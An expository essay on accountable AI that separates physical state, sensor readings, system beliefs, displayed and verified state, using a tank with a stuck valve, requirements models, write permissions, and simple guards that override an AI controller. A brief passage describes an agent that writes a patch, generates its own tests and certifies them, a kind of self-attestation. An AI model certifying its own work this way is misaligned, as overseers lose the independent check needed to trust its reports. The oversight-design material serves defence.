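# Distinguishing physical state, sensor readings and system beliefs in accountable AI

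## The five kinds of state and why accountability depends on telling them apart

Accountable AI is the field of engineering and governance concerned with whether people can establish what an AI system did, what evidence it acted on, and who must answer for the result. These questions matter most for systems that change something outside themselves, such as a car's driving software, a chemical plant's controller, or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) that alters a customer's booking. Such a system has no direct access to the state of the world, so it estimates that state from sensor readings. It also issues commands and displays information to people, who occasionally check the actual state themselves. Any of these readings, estimates, commands, displays or checks can be wrong while the others are right.

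Engineers tend to call all five kinds "state", and this causes problems. *State knowledge representation in the Mission Data System* (Dvorak, Rasmussen and Starbird, 2002), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), traced several mission failures to inadequate or inconsistent representations of state.

### A tank with a sticking valve

For example, an AI controller might open and close a water tank's inlet valve to hold the level at 2.0 m. At 14:00 the level sensor reads 2.0 m and the controller orders the valve closed. The valve sticks partly open and water keeps running in, but the sensor still reads 2.0 m. The operator's screen shows "closed". The controller assigns a 97% probability to the valve being closed, based only on its own order and the steady level reading. At 14:20 an inspector measures the level with a dipstick and finds 2.4 m of water.

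The *physical state* is how the relevant part of the world is, whether or not anything has measured it. Here, the valve is partly open and, if the dipstick is right, the water is 2.4 m deep. For a software agent, the equivalent is the actual content of the database, file or service it acts on. A *sensor reading* is the value a measuring device recorded at a given time, before interpretation. Here it is 2.0 m. A *belief* is the system's estimate of the physical state, with any uncertainty it attaches. The term does not imply consciousness. The controller's belief about the valve is "closed, 97%". The *displayed state* is what a screen, lamp or message shows a person about the world or the task, here the word "closed".

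A *verified state* is a claim about the physical state that passed a named check at a stated time. The check must be independent of the claim's source. The controller's claim that the level is 2.0 m fails the dipstick check, so the record lists the verified level as 2.4 m, measured by dipstick at 14:20.

Independence is the hardest part of that definition to meet. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on the security of AI agents, describes an agent that writes a software patch, generates the tests for it, summarises the results and certifies that they suffice. Accountability then becomes "a polished form of self-attestation". *Soei* (2026), a design for observing software agents at work, likewise treats an agent's report on a finished task as a claim that only independent evidence can upgrade. Checking the sensor's own output again would not be independent, but the dipstick is, because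 it shares no parts with the sensor or the controller.

Verified states can still be wrong, since an inspector can misread a measuring stick. They also cover only what the inspector checked. Nobody has looked at the valve. The rising water level is good evidence that the valve is not shut, but a second inflow would also raise the level.

The *commanded state* stands apart from these five. It is the state the system ordered, which the equipment may not have reached, and on its own it is evidence only of what the controller was trying to do. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), a paper on heavy wheeled robots, models the signal that actually gets to a valve as

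received signal = (1 − ε) × commanded signal + ε × fault signal

where ε lies between 0 and 1. In a healthy valve ε is 0 and the command arrives unchanged. At ε = 1 the command drops out of the equation altogether, and the valve stays wherever the fault has put it. A log of commands looks identical in both cases. *Sugar Shack 4.0* (2025) describes a plant whose software allows for this. On sending a valve command it stores the target value and marks the valve "pending". The mark changes to "moving" at the first message that the valve has left its starting position, and to "stopped" only once the valve reaches its target.

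Control engineers have long made most of these distinctions. JPL's *MDS Architecture*, which describes a framework for control software, draws a strict boundary between the control system and what it controls. It gives each physical state a separate software variable for the system's estimates and intentions, and treats measurements and commands as distinct from both. In safety engineering, Leveson (2026) likewise points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that controllers, whether people or machines, act on their beliefs about the process, and that those beliefs can be wrong.

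### Who answers for which disagreement

*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party answers to another for certain outcomes in certain contexts. Anyone who demands accountability must therefore settle who answers, to whom, and for what. On Kroll's account, the party that answers must be capable of bearing responsibility, so it must be a person or an organisation rather than the software that the records describe. A record that "the controller was 97% sure" may explain a flood, but it does not identify who must answer for it.

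Accountability relies on records. Kroll requires that they accurately describe what the system did, that they stay intact until someone reviews them, and that the reviewer can verify both. Records are not enough by themselves, because someone must also read them and act on them. Another obstacle is the problem of many hands, in which so many functions contribute to a failure that none of them answers for it, as happened with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

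Comparing the kinds of state in pairs narrows down who may be responsible for a fault. The faults in the table come largely from STPA, a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists failed actuators, inaccurate sensors, delayed feedback and a controller's wrong model of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) adds commands that never arrive or that arrive but have no effect.

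| Pair | Example | What the disagreement indicates | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded and physical | Ordered closed; valve partly open | Failed actuator, or an order that never arrived | Whoever maintains the valve, or the control network |
| Sensor reading and physical | Sensor reads 2.0 m; water stands at 2.4 m | Faulty sensor | Whoever installs and calibrates the sensor |
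| Sensor reading and belief | Sensor reads 2.4 m and rising; controller still 97% sure the valve is closed | Bad inference | The developer of the estimation software |
| Belief and displayed | Controller 60% sure; screen shows a plain "closed" | Misleading screen | The designer of the screen |
| Displayed and physical | Screen shows "closed"; valve partly open | Misleading screen, if it presents an order as a position; otherwise a fault earlier in the chain | The designer, or whoever answers for the earlier fault |
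| Verified and physical | Dipstick gave 2.4 m at 14:20; water now at 2.7 m | Outdated check | Whoever set the inspection interval, or relied on the old result |
| Verified and sensor reading | Dipstick 2.4 m; sensor 2.0 m at the same moment | Faulty sensor, or a misread dipstick | Whoever calibrates the sensor, or the inspector |
| Verified and belief | Dipstick result on file; controller still works with 2.0 m | A check whose result never reached the controller | Whoever runs the inspection procedure |

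The last column is a starting point for inquiry. Leveson distinguishes the events that led directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, such as a bad valve design, and the systemic reasons behind both, such as poor maintenance procedures or production pressure. The technician who last serviced the valve may be less responsible than the manager who doubled the service interval.

### What a merged record loses

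Suppose the plant's log has a single field for the valve, and at 14:10 the entry is "closed". The software may have copied the controller's order, or a failed position switch on the valve may have sent the wrong signal. The entry could also be an inference from the steady level, or a copy of the text on the operator's screen. The log entry would be the same in each case, although the faults and the people involved would differ.

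*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) states the problem in general form. A record E is sufficient to answer a yes-or-no question D if some procedure f, applied to E, returns the true answer in every case within the question's scope. If two histories within that scope leave the same E but have different true answers to D, any f must return the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them. No later analysis of the log can fix this, because the log lacks the information needed to tell the two histories apart. Protecting the log against tampering does not help either, since an intact log may never have contained the answer.

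Janssen writes about legal findings on AI agents, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment, but "did the sensor read 2.0 m at 14:10?" is a question of the same form. The criterion sets only a minimum, so a record that meets it may still be incomplete or false. Janssen also planned an experiment in which three expert panels would work from progressively richer records, but had no results to report as of July 2026. The case against merging therefore rests on sound logic, not yet on a measured improvement in investigations.

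In the tank example, merging the sensor reading with the belief would do the most harm. The controller assigned a 97% probability to something false. An investigator who has only that figure will suspect the estimation software. If the raw readings are also available, the 97% looks like a reasonable conclusion from a level that did not seem to change, and the investigator will suspect the sensor instead.

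The opposite failure, in which a system has good evidence but its belief does not follow it, is common in current language models. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models hospital records that grew over 240 decision points and asked at each one for the relevant evidence, the patient's current state and the next actions. The median model scored 48 for picking out evidence and 18 for the patient's state, where 100 is a perfect match with physicians' reference answers. Even when models recognised the relevant evidence, their later judgements failed to respond to it 74% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Part of the gap in scores may arise because judging the patient's state is harder than picking out evidence, but physicians who did a subset of the same cases scored 13 points above the models' average on patient state. A log of what such a model read would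 therefore not reliably show what it concluded.

Keeping separate records of commands and sensor readings makes a diagnosis possible but does not guarantee one. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) simulated a plant with two pumps and three tank-level sensors in which one pump lost 40% or 60% of its effect. The diagnostic method received the commands and the sensor readings but not the pump's real output. It learned from healthy recordings how the readings respond to each command, then looked for a change in that response. Twenty minutes after the fault began, it had singled out the faulty pump in 113 of 120 recordings. A simpler comparison using the same data and the same underlying model did so in 70, and in most of the others it could not rule out either pump. All the methods had both records, so the study does not measure how merging them would affect diagnosis, but a method that uses the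 relation between command and reading cannot run on a log that keeps only one. Niggemann notes that telling a damaged pump from a blocked pipe still requires physical evidence.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that when one fault's effect on a system's outputs overlaps with the effects other faults could produce, no fixed linear test on those outputs can isolate it at that moment. Someone then has to measure the physical state directly.

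### Three demands on the record

Kroll's definition doesn't specify exactly what a record must let a reviewer do. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) does so for AI that reasons over years of patient records. It calls such reasoning accountable if a third party can, for any conclusion, reconstruct the evidence the system was aware of at the time, tell what the system observed from what it inferred, predicted or simulated, and identify whether the conclusion is about an association or a cause.

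*Evidence* here means a sensor reading or other observation that is stored with its source and times and never edited afterwards. Reconstructing it requires a log of both the time of measurement and the *awareness time*, when the evidence first affected the system's belief. Suppose the inspector dips the tank at 14:20 but enters the result, 2.4 m, at 15:00. If the log keeps only the time of measurement, the controller appears to have ignored the reading for forty minutes. Nobody can work out the awareness time later from the entry's content, because the content is the same whenever the entry arrives.

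The distinction between observation and inference also applies to missing data. "The overflow switch has not tripped" and "there is no signal from the overflow switch" call for different responses. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of language models that infer mental health from young people's social media conversations, found that several models treated missing evidence as evidence of a low score. It proposes that systems report separately what they observed, what they inferred and what remains unestablished. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for inspectable AI output, similarly labels every signal as measured, heuristic, synthesized or unavailable.

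"A steady level usually goes with a closed valve" is an association, while "closing the valve will stop the rise" is a causal claim. The association fails when the sensor freezes, because a frozen sensor also reports a steady level.

Pissarra and Souza both work for MyndwareMed, which has a commercial platform built on the architecture they recommend, and their paper reports no empirical results. They also concede that their requirements follow from their own definition of accountability and are not a theorem. The requirements are therefore useful as a checklist, but the paper gives no evidence that a system that meets them performs better. Pissarra and Souza list five objects, which are true state, observations, evidence, belief and simulated state. This list differs from the one used for the tank, and it omits the operator's screen and the inspector's check, both of which a plant needs.

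### The cost of separation, and the missing view from nowhere

Keeping these records takes storage and effort. A tank needs little storage. An order, a reading, a belief, a display and a check, each stored every second as an eight-byte value with an eight-byte time stamp, come to about 7 megabytes a day. A car with a dozen cameras would need far more. Effort is the more serious problem, as JPL found. *An Ontology for State Analysis* (Wagner, Rouquette and colleagues, 2012) reports that the early tools for JPL's state-based design method never caught on with systems engineers because they were hard to use and took significant work to build and maintain.

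Builders can, however, match the effort to the stakes. Pissarra and Souza set out tiers of requirements. Any record that other components treat as authoritative needs a known source for each entry and a way to query past states. A record that feeds safety-critical decisions also needs explicit uncertainty and automatic constraint checks, and one that includes forecasts needs tested calibration. Belief and evidence can share a database as long as a reviewer can tell them apart. Metrologists reason similarly. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) from JCGM, the international committee that sets the field's terms, recommends balancing effort against outcome and allows that a spreadsheet is sometimes enough. A garden tank may need only the order and the reading, each with its time, while a tank of solvent above a workshop needs the full set.

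The other objection, a philosophical one, is that there is no point in listing the physical state because nobody has direct access to it. On this view, the dipstick is one more measuring device, and the inspector's 2.4 m is one more reading. Metrologists accept the premise that nobody has direct access. JCGM's *true quantity value*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, describes the true value of a quantity as unknowable in practice, and notes that some approaches drop the concept and assess only whether measurement results are compatible with one another.

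The other four kinds of state are judged against the physical state, which is not itself a field in the database. JCGM's guide describes a measurement as an estimate of the true value, and uncertainty as the doubt about that value that remains after measuring. Neither description makes sense unless there is something to estimate. Suppose the sensor and the dipstick are each accurate to within 2 cm, and both measured the tank at 14:20, but their readings differ by 40 cm. At least one reading of the water level is wrong, and an investigator can know that before finding out which.

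## Defining each signal and dividing the work between components

Separate records help little if their labels are ambiguous. The plant's designers have to define "valve closed" before anyone logs it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was on in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "valve shut" referred to.

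### The four-variable model

Engineers can use the four-variable model to define what each signal means before they write any software. In *Functional documents for computer systems*, Parnas and Madey (1995) place two groups of quantities in the world and two in the computer. *Monitored* quantities are those the user wants the system to measure, and *controlled* quantities are those it is meant to control. *Inputs* are the values that sensors and other devices write to the computer's input registers, which are small memory cells. *Outputs* are the values that the software writes to the output registers, which drive devices such as a valve motor. Each quantity is a function of time, so the model can express delays and deadlines.

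For the tank, m is the true water level in metres and c is the true opening of the inlet valve, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The input i is the number, in millimetres, that the level sensor writes to its register. The output o is the software's command, 0 for "close" and 1 for "open". The word on the operator's screen is also a controlled quantity, because Parnas and Madey count readings on visible displays as part of the world.

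Five relations connect the variables. Each is a set of permitted or possible pairs rather than a formula with a single answer, because real devices are imprecise.

| Relation | Connects | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| NAT (nature) | m and c | What physics allows: with the valve shut and no other inflow, the level cannot rise |
| REQ (requirements) | m and c | What the owner accepts: the valve is shut within 5 seconds of the level reaching 2.02 m |
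| IN | m and i | How the sensor behaves: the register holds the level to within 20 mm, at most 1 second late |
| OUT | o and c | How the valve behaves: it is shut within 3 seconds of the output changing to 0 |
| SOF (software) | i and o | How the software behaves: the output changes to 0 within 1 second of the input reaching 2,000 |

The software is acceptable if, for all m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

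Whenever the sensor, the software, the valve and the physics all behave as documented, the result must be acceptable to the owner. The tank's figures meet this condition. A sensor that reads 20 mm low shows 2,000 when the water is at 2.02 m, and the three delays add up to 5 seconds. If the owner had set a limit of 4 seconds, the valve could have closed too late even though every part met its own specification. Whoever failed to add up the delays would then be at fault.

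The condition also holds, whatever the software does, if IN or OUT is false, which means that a device is broken. By 14:10 during the fault, the register still holds 2,000 while the water is at about 2.2 m, and the valve is partly open ten minutes after the order to close. Both relations are false, so software that does nothing about the rising water still counts as acceptable. If designers document only how healthy equipment behaves, the condition requires nothing of the software when equipment fails.

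As a remedy, Parnas and Madey propose writing additional "fail-soft" versions of the relations, which assume less about the devices and demand less of the result, and requiring the software to satisfy all of them. A version for the tank could drop the assumption that the valve responds to commands, and require an alarm within two minutes if the level keeps rising after a command to close. That version would not have helped here, because the level sensor had frozen too. A version that covers both faults needs a second source of information about the water.

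*From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model* points out that the model only sets bounds on the software and leaves engineers to work out how to stay within them. Lempia and Miller (2009) offer a way to do this in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration, by splitting SOF into three steps. The software first builds an image of each monitored quantity from the inputs, then applies the owner's requirement to that image, and finally converts the result into outputs. They warn that the image of an aircraft's altitude always lags behind the true altitude and differs from it somewhat. The tank's designers would call this image a belief, and it has a separate name from the altitude in the model.

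### The world and the machine

Jackson and Pamela Zave made a related distinction between the *machine*, meaning the computer with the software to be built, and the *environment*, the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect. Zave calls the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned. The tank's owner, for example, wants water to stop entering at about 2.0 m and does not care what a register contains.

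The machine can affect the environment only through events and states that the two share. In Jackson's example of a lift, the machine shares the motor switch and the floor sensors with the environment, but not the position of the lift car. The tank's controller shares two registers with its environment, and neither the water nor the valve. Three separate statements therefore have to fit together:

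- The *requirement* R is about the world: water stops entering at about 2.0 m.
- The *specification* S is about the shared registers only: when the input reaches 2,000, the output changes to 0 within a second.
- The *environment assertions* E connect the two: the input follows the water, and an output of 0 shuts the valve.

Jackson requires that the requirement (R) follow from the properties of the environment (E) and the specification (S) together. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* also distinguishes requirements from specifications, using a car as the example. The requirement is "The handbrake shall be released if the motor regime is physically raised", while the specification refers only to the software variables for the handbrake and the motor.

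This structure is useful after a failure as well as before it. If R follows from E and S, and the log proves that the software did what S requires, then a flood means that at least one assertion in E was false. The investigator then has a short list of assertions to check. Lempia and Miller recommend filing each assumption under the outside entity that has to make it true, such as the sensor or the operator's panel. For accountability, the entry should also name a person or an organisation, because a sensor cannot be held responsible.

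Jackson also describes a tool that was missing at Three Mile Island, the *designation*, which pairs a term with a rule, in ordinary language, for recognising what the term refers to in the world. A term without a designation must be formally defined using terms that have one. In Jackson's warehouse example, the *expected* stock is defined as the sum of all recorded deliveries and withdrawals. The *actual* stock is what someone finds by counting, and needs its own designation. The statement that the two are equal is then a claim about the world, which theft would make false. A plant can likewise calculate an expected water level from past inflow and outflow, but that figure needs a different name from the measured level. For a booking agent, the same distinction applies between the bookings it has sent and the rows in the airline's database.

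### When the process model no longer matches the process

Such definitions matter for safety because, as Leveson observes, controllers act on their beliefs. In her account, a controller holds those beliefs in a *process model*, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. In software the process model may be a handful of variables, and feedback from the process keeps it up to date. If the feedback is missing, late or misleading, the model no longer matches the process, and the controller may issue an order that would have been right in a different situation. Leveson stresses that this can happen without any component failing. Software does not wear out, but it can do what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe, and most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements.

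Thomas uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The craft's legs vibrated as they deployed, which produced a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer's process model changed to "on the ground", and the computer shut down the descent engines, as its specification required. The lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. The signal was called "touchdown", but a designation based on what triggered it would have been closer to "a leg has moved". Writing that designation down would have given engineers a reason to ask what else could move a leg.

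The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for the hazard-analysis method introduced earlier, describes how to identify the signals a controller needs. The analyst starts with the controller's responsibilities, lists the facts that the process model must contain for each, and then looks for feedback that could supply those facts. For example, an aircraft's brake controller must engage the brakes on landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed. Switches that sense weight on the wheels can provide this feedback.

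The same exercise reveals a gap in the tank's sensors. To stop filling at 2.0 m, the controller needs the water level and some indication of whether water is still coming in. The plant has a sensor for the level but none for the inflow, so the controller had to infer the valve's position. Suppose the owner now installs a flow meter in the inlet pipe.

### A definition for every signal

Once the designers have listed the signals, they can write an entry for each one. The steps below draw on Jackson and on Lempia and Miller.

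1. **State what the signal stands for**, as a rule that a stranger could apply. A good test is to ask what physical event makes the value change. If the only such event is the controller's own order, the signal is not evidence of the valve's position, whatever its name.
2. **Give the unit, range and accuracy**, with a reason for each figure.
3. **Name the source**, meaning the device, person or program that produces the value, and how late the value can be when it arrives.
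4. **Set an age limit**, and decide what the system does when a value exceeds it.
5. **Mark the signal as commanded, measured, estimated or verified.** A copy keeps the mark of the original.
6. **Record the assumptions that connect the signal to the world**, and who answers for them.

For the tank, the first five steps might produce these entries.

| Signal | Stands for | Unit, range and accuracy | Source | Age limit | Kind |
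|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading | Height of the water above the tank floor, at the sensor | m, 0 to 3.0, ±0.02 | Level sensor | 10 seconds | Measured |
| Inflow reading | Water passing through the inlet pipe | litres per minute, 0 to 150, ±2 | Flow meter | 10 seconds | Measured |
| Valve order | The last position sent to the valve motor | open or closed | Guard (described below) | Until the next order | Commanded |
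| Valve estimate | Probability that the valve lets no water through | 0 to 1 | Estimator | 10 seconds | Estimated |
| Dipstick level | Height of the wet mark on a stick held upright on the tank floor | m, 0 to 3.0, ±0.02 | Inspector | 1 minute while water may be entering | Verified |

The age limits depend on how fast the water level can change. If a fully open valve raises the level by 6 cm per minute, and the designers will tolerate 1 cm of error from delay, a level reading is good for 10 seconds. The partly open valve raised the level by 40 cm in twenty minutes, or 2 cm per minute. At that rate, the inspector's 2.4 m is off by 2 cm after one minute, which equals the dipstick's tolerance, and by 30 cm after fifteen. A verified value therefore needs an age limit as much as a sensor reading does.

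Lempia and Miller give every monitored quantity a status, such as "valid", "unknown" or "stale", and the system behaves differently for each. The status must start at a value that prevents the system from using the quantity until the first successful reading. They mention several serious accidents in which systems relied on values that were unknown or out of date.

The handbook's worked example, the thermostat of an incubator for newborn babies, shows how detailed these definitions can be. The software receives the temperature as a whole number equal to degrees Fahrenheit multiplied by 256. The number is accurate to within 20 units, or about 0.08 °F, and at most 0.2 milliseconds late. If it corresponds to less than 68 °F or more than 105 °F, the software marks the temperature as invalid and substitutes a fixed value. Despite this detail, the handbook is inconsistent about the upper substitute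 value, giving 110 °F in the table and 105 °F in the explanation below it.

Replacing a reading in this way also destroys evidence unless the system keeps the original number. A reading of 9.7 m from a tank 3 m deep points to an electrical fault. If the software clips that reading to 3.0 m, the tank appears to be full.

Carmakers have to agree on such definitions across many suppliers. ISO's *Road vehicles*, part 2 of the ISO 23150 series, defines the interface between a vehicle's sensors and the fusion unit, which combines their data into one picture of the surroundings. The final draft went to a vote in February 2026, and the new series replaces a single standard from 2023. When a sensor reports objects that might move, it must send a version number for the interface, the identity of each contributing sensor, a time stamp and a data qualifier, along with an identifier for each object and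 the probability that the object exists. The standard also contains something close to a designation, because it classes objects as potentially moving if they have moved in the past and are not definitely fixed structures, so a car that has just parked still counts.

These signals cover most of the steps above, but they are estimates rather than readings. The sensor computes the probability that an object exists from its raw data, which the standard excludes from its scope. An accident investigator who had only the data sent across this interface could establish what each sensor reported to the fusion unit, but not whether the sensor had processed its raw signal correctly. A manufacturer that wants evidence in the strict sense has to record the data before the sensor processes it.

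### Which component may write what

Signal definitions hold only if no program can put a value in the wrong place. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the usual engineering solution, *partitioning*. Designers separate the parts that prevent hazards from those that provide general functions, keep the hazard-prevention parts as small and simple as possible, and protect them from the rest. They point out that logging may also belong among the protected parts because investigators depend on it, and cite the difficulty of proving conclusively that Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, had failed.

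Applied to the tank, partitioning could lead to the following permissions.

| Component | May write | Must not write | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor software and inspectors | New entries in the evidence store | Changes to existing entries | A correction must leave the original visible |
| Estimator | Beliefs | Evidence | An inference filed as an observation would count twice |
| Display service | The screen, and a record of what it showed | Evidence or beliefs | A word on a screen is not an observation of the valve |
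| Checker | Verified results | Orders or beliefs | A check must be independent of the work it tests |
| AI controller | Requests for action | The valve register, evidence or verified results | An error in the controller should reach neither the valve nor the record |
| Guard | The valve register, and a record of each decision | Sensor evidence or verified results | Approval of an order does not prove its effect |

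The *evidence store* accepts only additions. If an inspector misreads the dipstick and enters 2.4 m instead of 2.1 m, the correction is a new entry that points to the old one. If the correction overwrote the old entry, an investigator could not tell why the controller had acted on 2.4 m before the correction.

The estimator is barred from writing evidence so that it cannot count its own conclusions as new observations. Suppose it starts from even odds, weighs the available readings, and arrives at a 97% probability that the valve is closed, or odds of about 32 to 1. If it records that conclusion as a new observation and counts it again in the next cycle, the odds rise to about 1,045 to 1, a probability of 99.9%, even though there has been no new reading of the valve. The next part of the design covers how the estimator should update its beliefs, but no update method can repair evidence that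 contains the estimator's own conclusions.

Most components may read far more than they may write. The estimator should read the checker's results, since a dipstick measurement can help prevent a flood only if it reaches the controller. The checker is the exception because it should reach its result without using the controller's account of what happened, so that the check remains independent.

A written rule does not enforce these permissions. The database has to reject any attempt to change an old entry, and the AI controller must have no access to the valve register. Bloomfield and Rushby rank the mechanisms that make a running system respect its architecture among the most difficult engineering problems in computer science, and advise designers to use only well-proven mechanisms. No such mechanism can ensure that an entry is true, because permissions only determine who can add it.

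### The case for a simple guard

In the last row of the table, a small conventional program, the *guard*, can override a much more capable AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby call the reasoning behind this the *dependability* perspective. In conventional safety engineering, people must understand a critical component almost completely before they rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI based on machine learning, because its behaviour comes from training and may depend on billions of weights. They therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand and check.

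Bloomfield and Rushby argue that even extensive testing cannot replace understanding a system, because it would take too long. For a commercial aircraft, the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Testing alone would need about a billion hours, which is roughly 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

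Prior understanding of a system can reduce the testing it needs. If engineers have good grounds for believing that a system contains no critical faults, n hours of successful testing can support confidence in about 10n further hours. A new system that must be trusted for 100,000 hours in its first year of service would then need 10,000 hours of tests, and that year's experience would support confidence in the next. This reasoning can apply to a guard of a few dozen lines of code that prevents the inlet valve from opening when a float switch signals high water, but may not apply to a neural network, because the grounds for prior confidence are missing.

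The opposing approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the *trustworthiness* perspective, tries to establish confidence in the AI itself through analysis, testing and restrictions. They do not dismiss it, because their own approach has a serious difficulty. A guard has to detect the situation it is guarding against. A float switch can detect high water, but no comparably simple device can detect every vehicle that shares the road with a self-driving car, so the car's guard would itself need AI. They suggest ways to reduce the trust placed in such a guard, including diverse designs and several layers of defence, with a conventional component at the bottom if possible. They accept that most systems will fall somewhere between the two perspectives.

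A simple guard can still enforce a wrong requirement. If the Mars Polar Lander had had a guard that permitted engine shutdown only after a touchdown signal, engineers could have checked every line of its code and it would still have approved the shutdown. A guard helps against errors in the component it supervises, but it shares any error in the information they both use.

### A valid check that goes stale

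An age limit in seconds works for values that decay gradually, but some values become useless in an instant. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an AI agent helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent runs a readiness check on her draft application, which passes. Oma later changes one of the required fields. The agent's context, the messages it works from, still contains the pass. That result is still true of the earlier draft, but the agent is about to submit the changed one.

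Alglave and Cousot's guard examines the sequence of events, because a time limit would miss an edit that Oma makes two seconds after the readiness check. Before accepting a step, the guard tests the claim behind it, the current evidence for that claim, the authority to act, and the proposed change to the world. An edit between the readiness check and the submission invalidates the evidence, so the agent must run the check again. In the tank example, an inspector's finding that the valve is shut should lapse as soon as anyone orders the valve to move, even if an order to close it follows a minute later. The definition of every verified signal therefore also needs a field listing the events that cancel the signal.

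Their framework also distinguishes a missing finding from a negative one. The evidence may support a claim, its negation, both, or neither. If the flow meter sends nothing, the evidence supports neither the claim "no water is entering" nor its negation, and an unsettled claim does not justify an action.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a system with such a guard obeys its policy if three conditions hold. Every accepted step must have passed the guard's checks, passing those checks must imply that the policy permits the step, and the event records must match what the components returned. The last condition is a strong reason to restrict write permissions, because the proof would no longer apply to the plant if the AI controller could edit the record of a check.

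The proof relies on the people who build the system to supply the policy, the rules of the domain and the meaning of each message, and the framework does not test whether these are right. The guard can block only the steps that the system controls. It can stop the agent from submitting the form, but not Oma from editing it. If no component observes the edit, the sequence of events will not contain it.

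### Telling a shut valve from a stuck one

The guard's usefulness depends on what it can observe. Alglave and Cousot call a guard *sound* if it accepts an observation only when every possible situation matching that observation passes the checks. They prove that a sound guard can accept exactly the right cases if and only if situations that produce the same observation always require the same decision. This is the same reasoning as in Janssen's argument about records, applied before the action instead of after it.

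Suppose staff have drained the tank back to 2.0 m and removed the faulty level sensor for repair. The controller requests permission to close the drain. Closing it is safe if the inlet valve is shut. If the valve is still stuck partly open, water enters at 40 litres per minute. In a tank with a floor area of 2 m², this raises the level by 2 cm per minute, so a tank 3 m deep would overflow after 50 minutes. The guard has the reading from the new flow meter, but the meter also shows 0 when it is dead, so a reading of 0 doesn't establish that the valve is shut.

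| Situation | Right decision | Flow meter alone | Flow meter and position switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve shut, meter working | Approve | 0 | 0, shut |
| Valve shut, meter dead | Approve | 0 | 0, shut |
| Valve stuck open, meter working | Refuse | 40 | 40, not shut |
| Valve stuck open, meter dead | Refuse | 0 | 0, not shut |

A reading of 0 fits three situations, and in one of them approval would flood the building, so a sound guard must refuse at 0. It must also refuse at 40, which means it never approves anything. The tank is safe from this error, but the staff cannot use the tank, and someone will eventually bypass the guard. Better software would not help, because the reading lacks the information needed to tell the three situations apart.

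A switch on the valve that reports whether the stem has reached its closed position solves the problem. It separates the two groups in the last column, so the guard can approve exactly when the valve is shut. Staff could also open the valve briefly and see whether the meter responds, which would reveal a dead meter without any new equipment. A table on paper is enough to choose observations for four situations, but the choice becomes hard in a large plant. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a given number of observation services is enough is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

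The result holds only for the situations that the designers list. If they leave out dead meters, a reading of 0 always means a shut valve in their analysis, and the guard is exact for the listed situations but dangerous in the plant. If the position switch also sticks at "shut" while the meter is dead and the valve is open, the guard receives the same observation as it would from a healthy system. The designers must then add a third source of information or decide not to protect against three simultaneous faults. The second choice may be reasonable, but it is an assumption about the world, so the list of assumptions should include it and name the person who made it.

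The same reasoning applies to the explanation for a refusal. Alglave and Cousot require a reported reason to hold in every situation that matches the observation. If the guard has only the flow meter and it reads 0, the guard must not log "inlet valve stuck open", because the valve is shut in two of the three matching situations. It can log "no evidence that the inlet valve is shut", and a technician who reads that will check the meter as well as the valve.

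## Testing sensor readings against the physical world

The guard's observations come from sensors, and a single reading seldom shows that a sensor is wrong. Suppose the tank's owner repairs the frozen level sensor and installs two more of the same type, so the plant has sensors A, B and C. All three measure the water pressure at the tank floor and convert it to a height.

### How readings go wrong

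| Fault | Example in the tank | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ripples on the surface | Readings scatter around a steady average |
| Drift | Deposits build up on the sensor | The gap between reading and dipstick grows over weeks |
| Stuck value | The sensor's electronics freeze | The same number repeats exactly |
| Delay | Software averages the last minute of readings | The reading is too low while water rises, too high while it falls, and right when the water is still |
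| Poor placement | The sensor sits under the inlet | An error appears only while water flows in |
| Deliberate interference | Someone alters the signal in the cable | Whatever the attacker chooses, including a normal pattern |

Averaging many readings reduces noise. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has a tenth of the scatter of a single reading. Averaging does not correct the other faults, and it introduces delay. The readings in a one-minute average are 30 seconds old on average, so when the valve is fully open and the water is rising 6 cm per minute, the result is 3 cm too low.

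Software could have raised an alarm about the stuck sensor in the original incident long before the inspector arrived. Readings from a healthy sensor that records whole millimetres normally vary by a few millimetres, even in still water. At one reading per second, twenty minutes of "2,000" is 1,200 identical values. A log that rounds to "2.0 m" removes this clue, because a healthy sensor then also repeats the same value.

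### Indication, measured value and uncertainty

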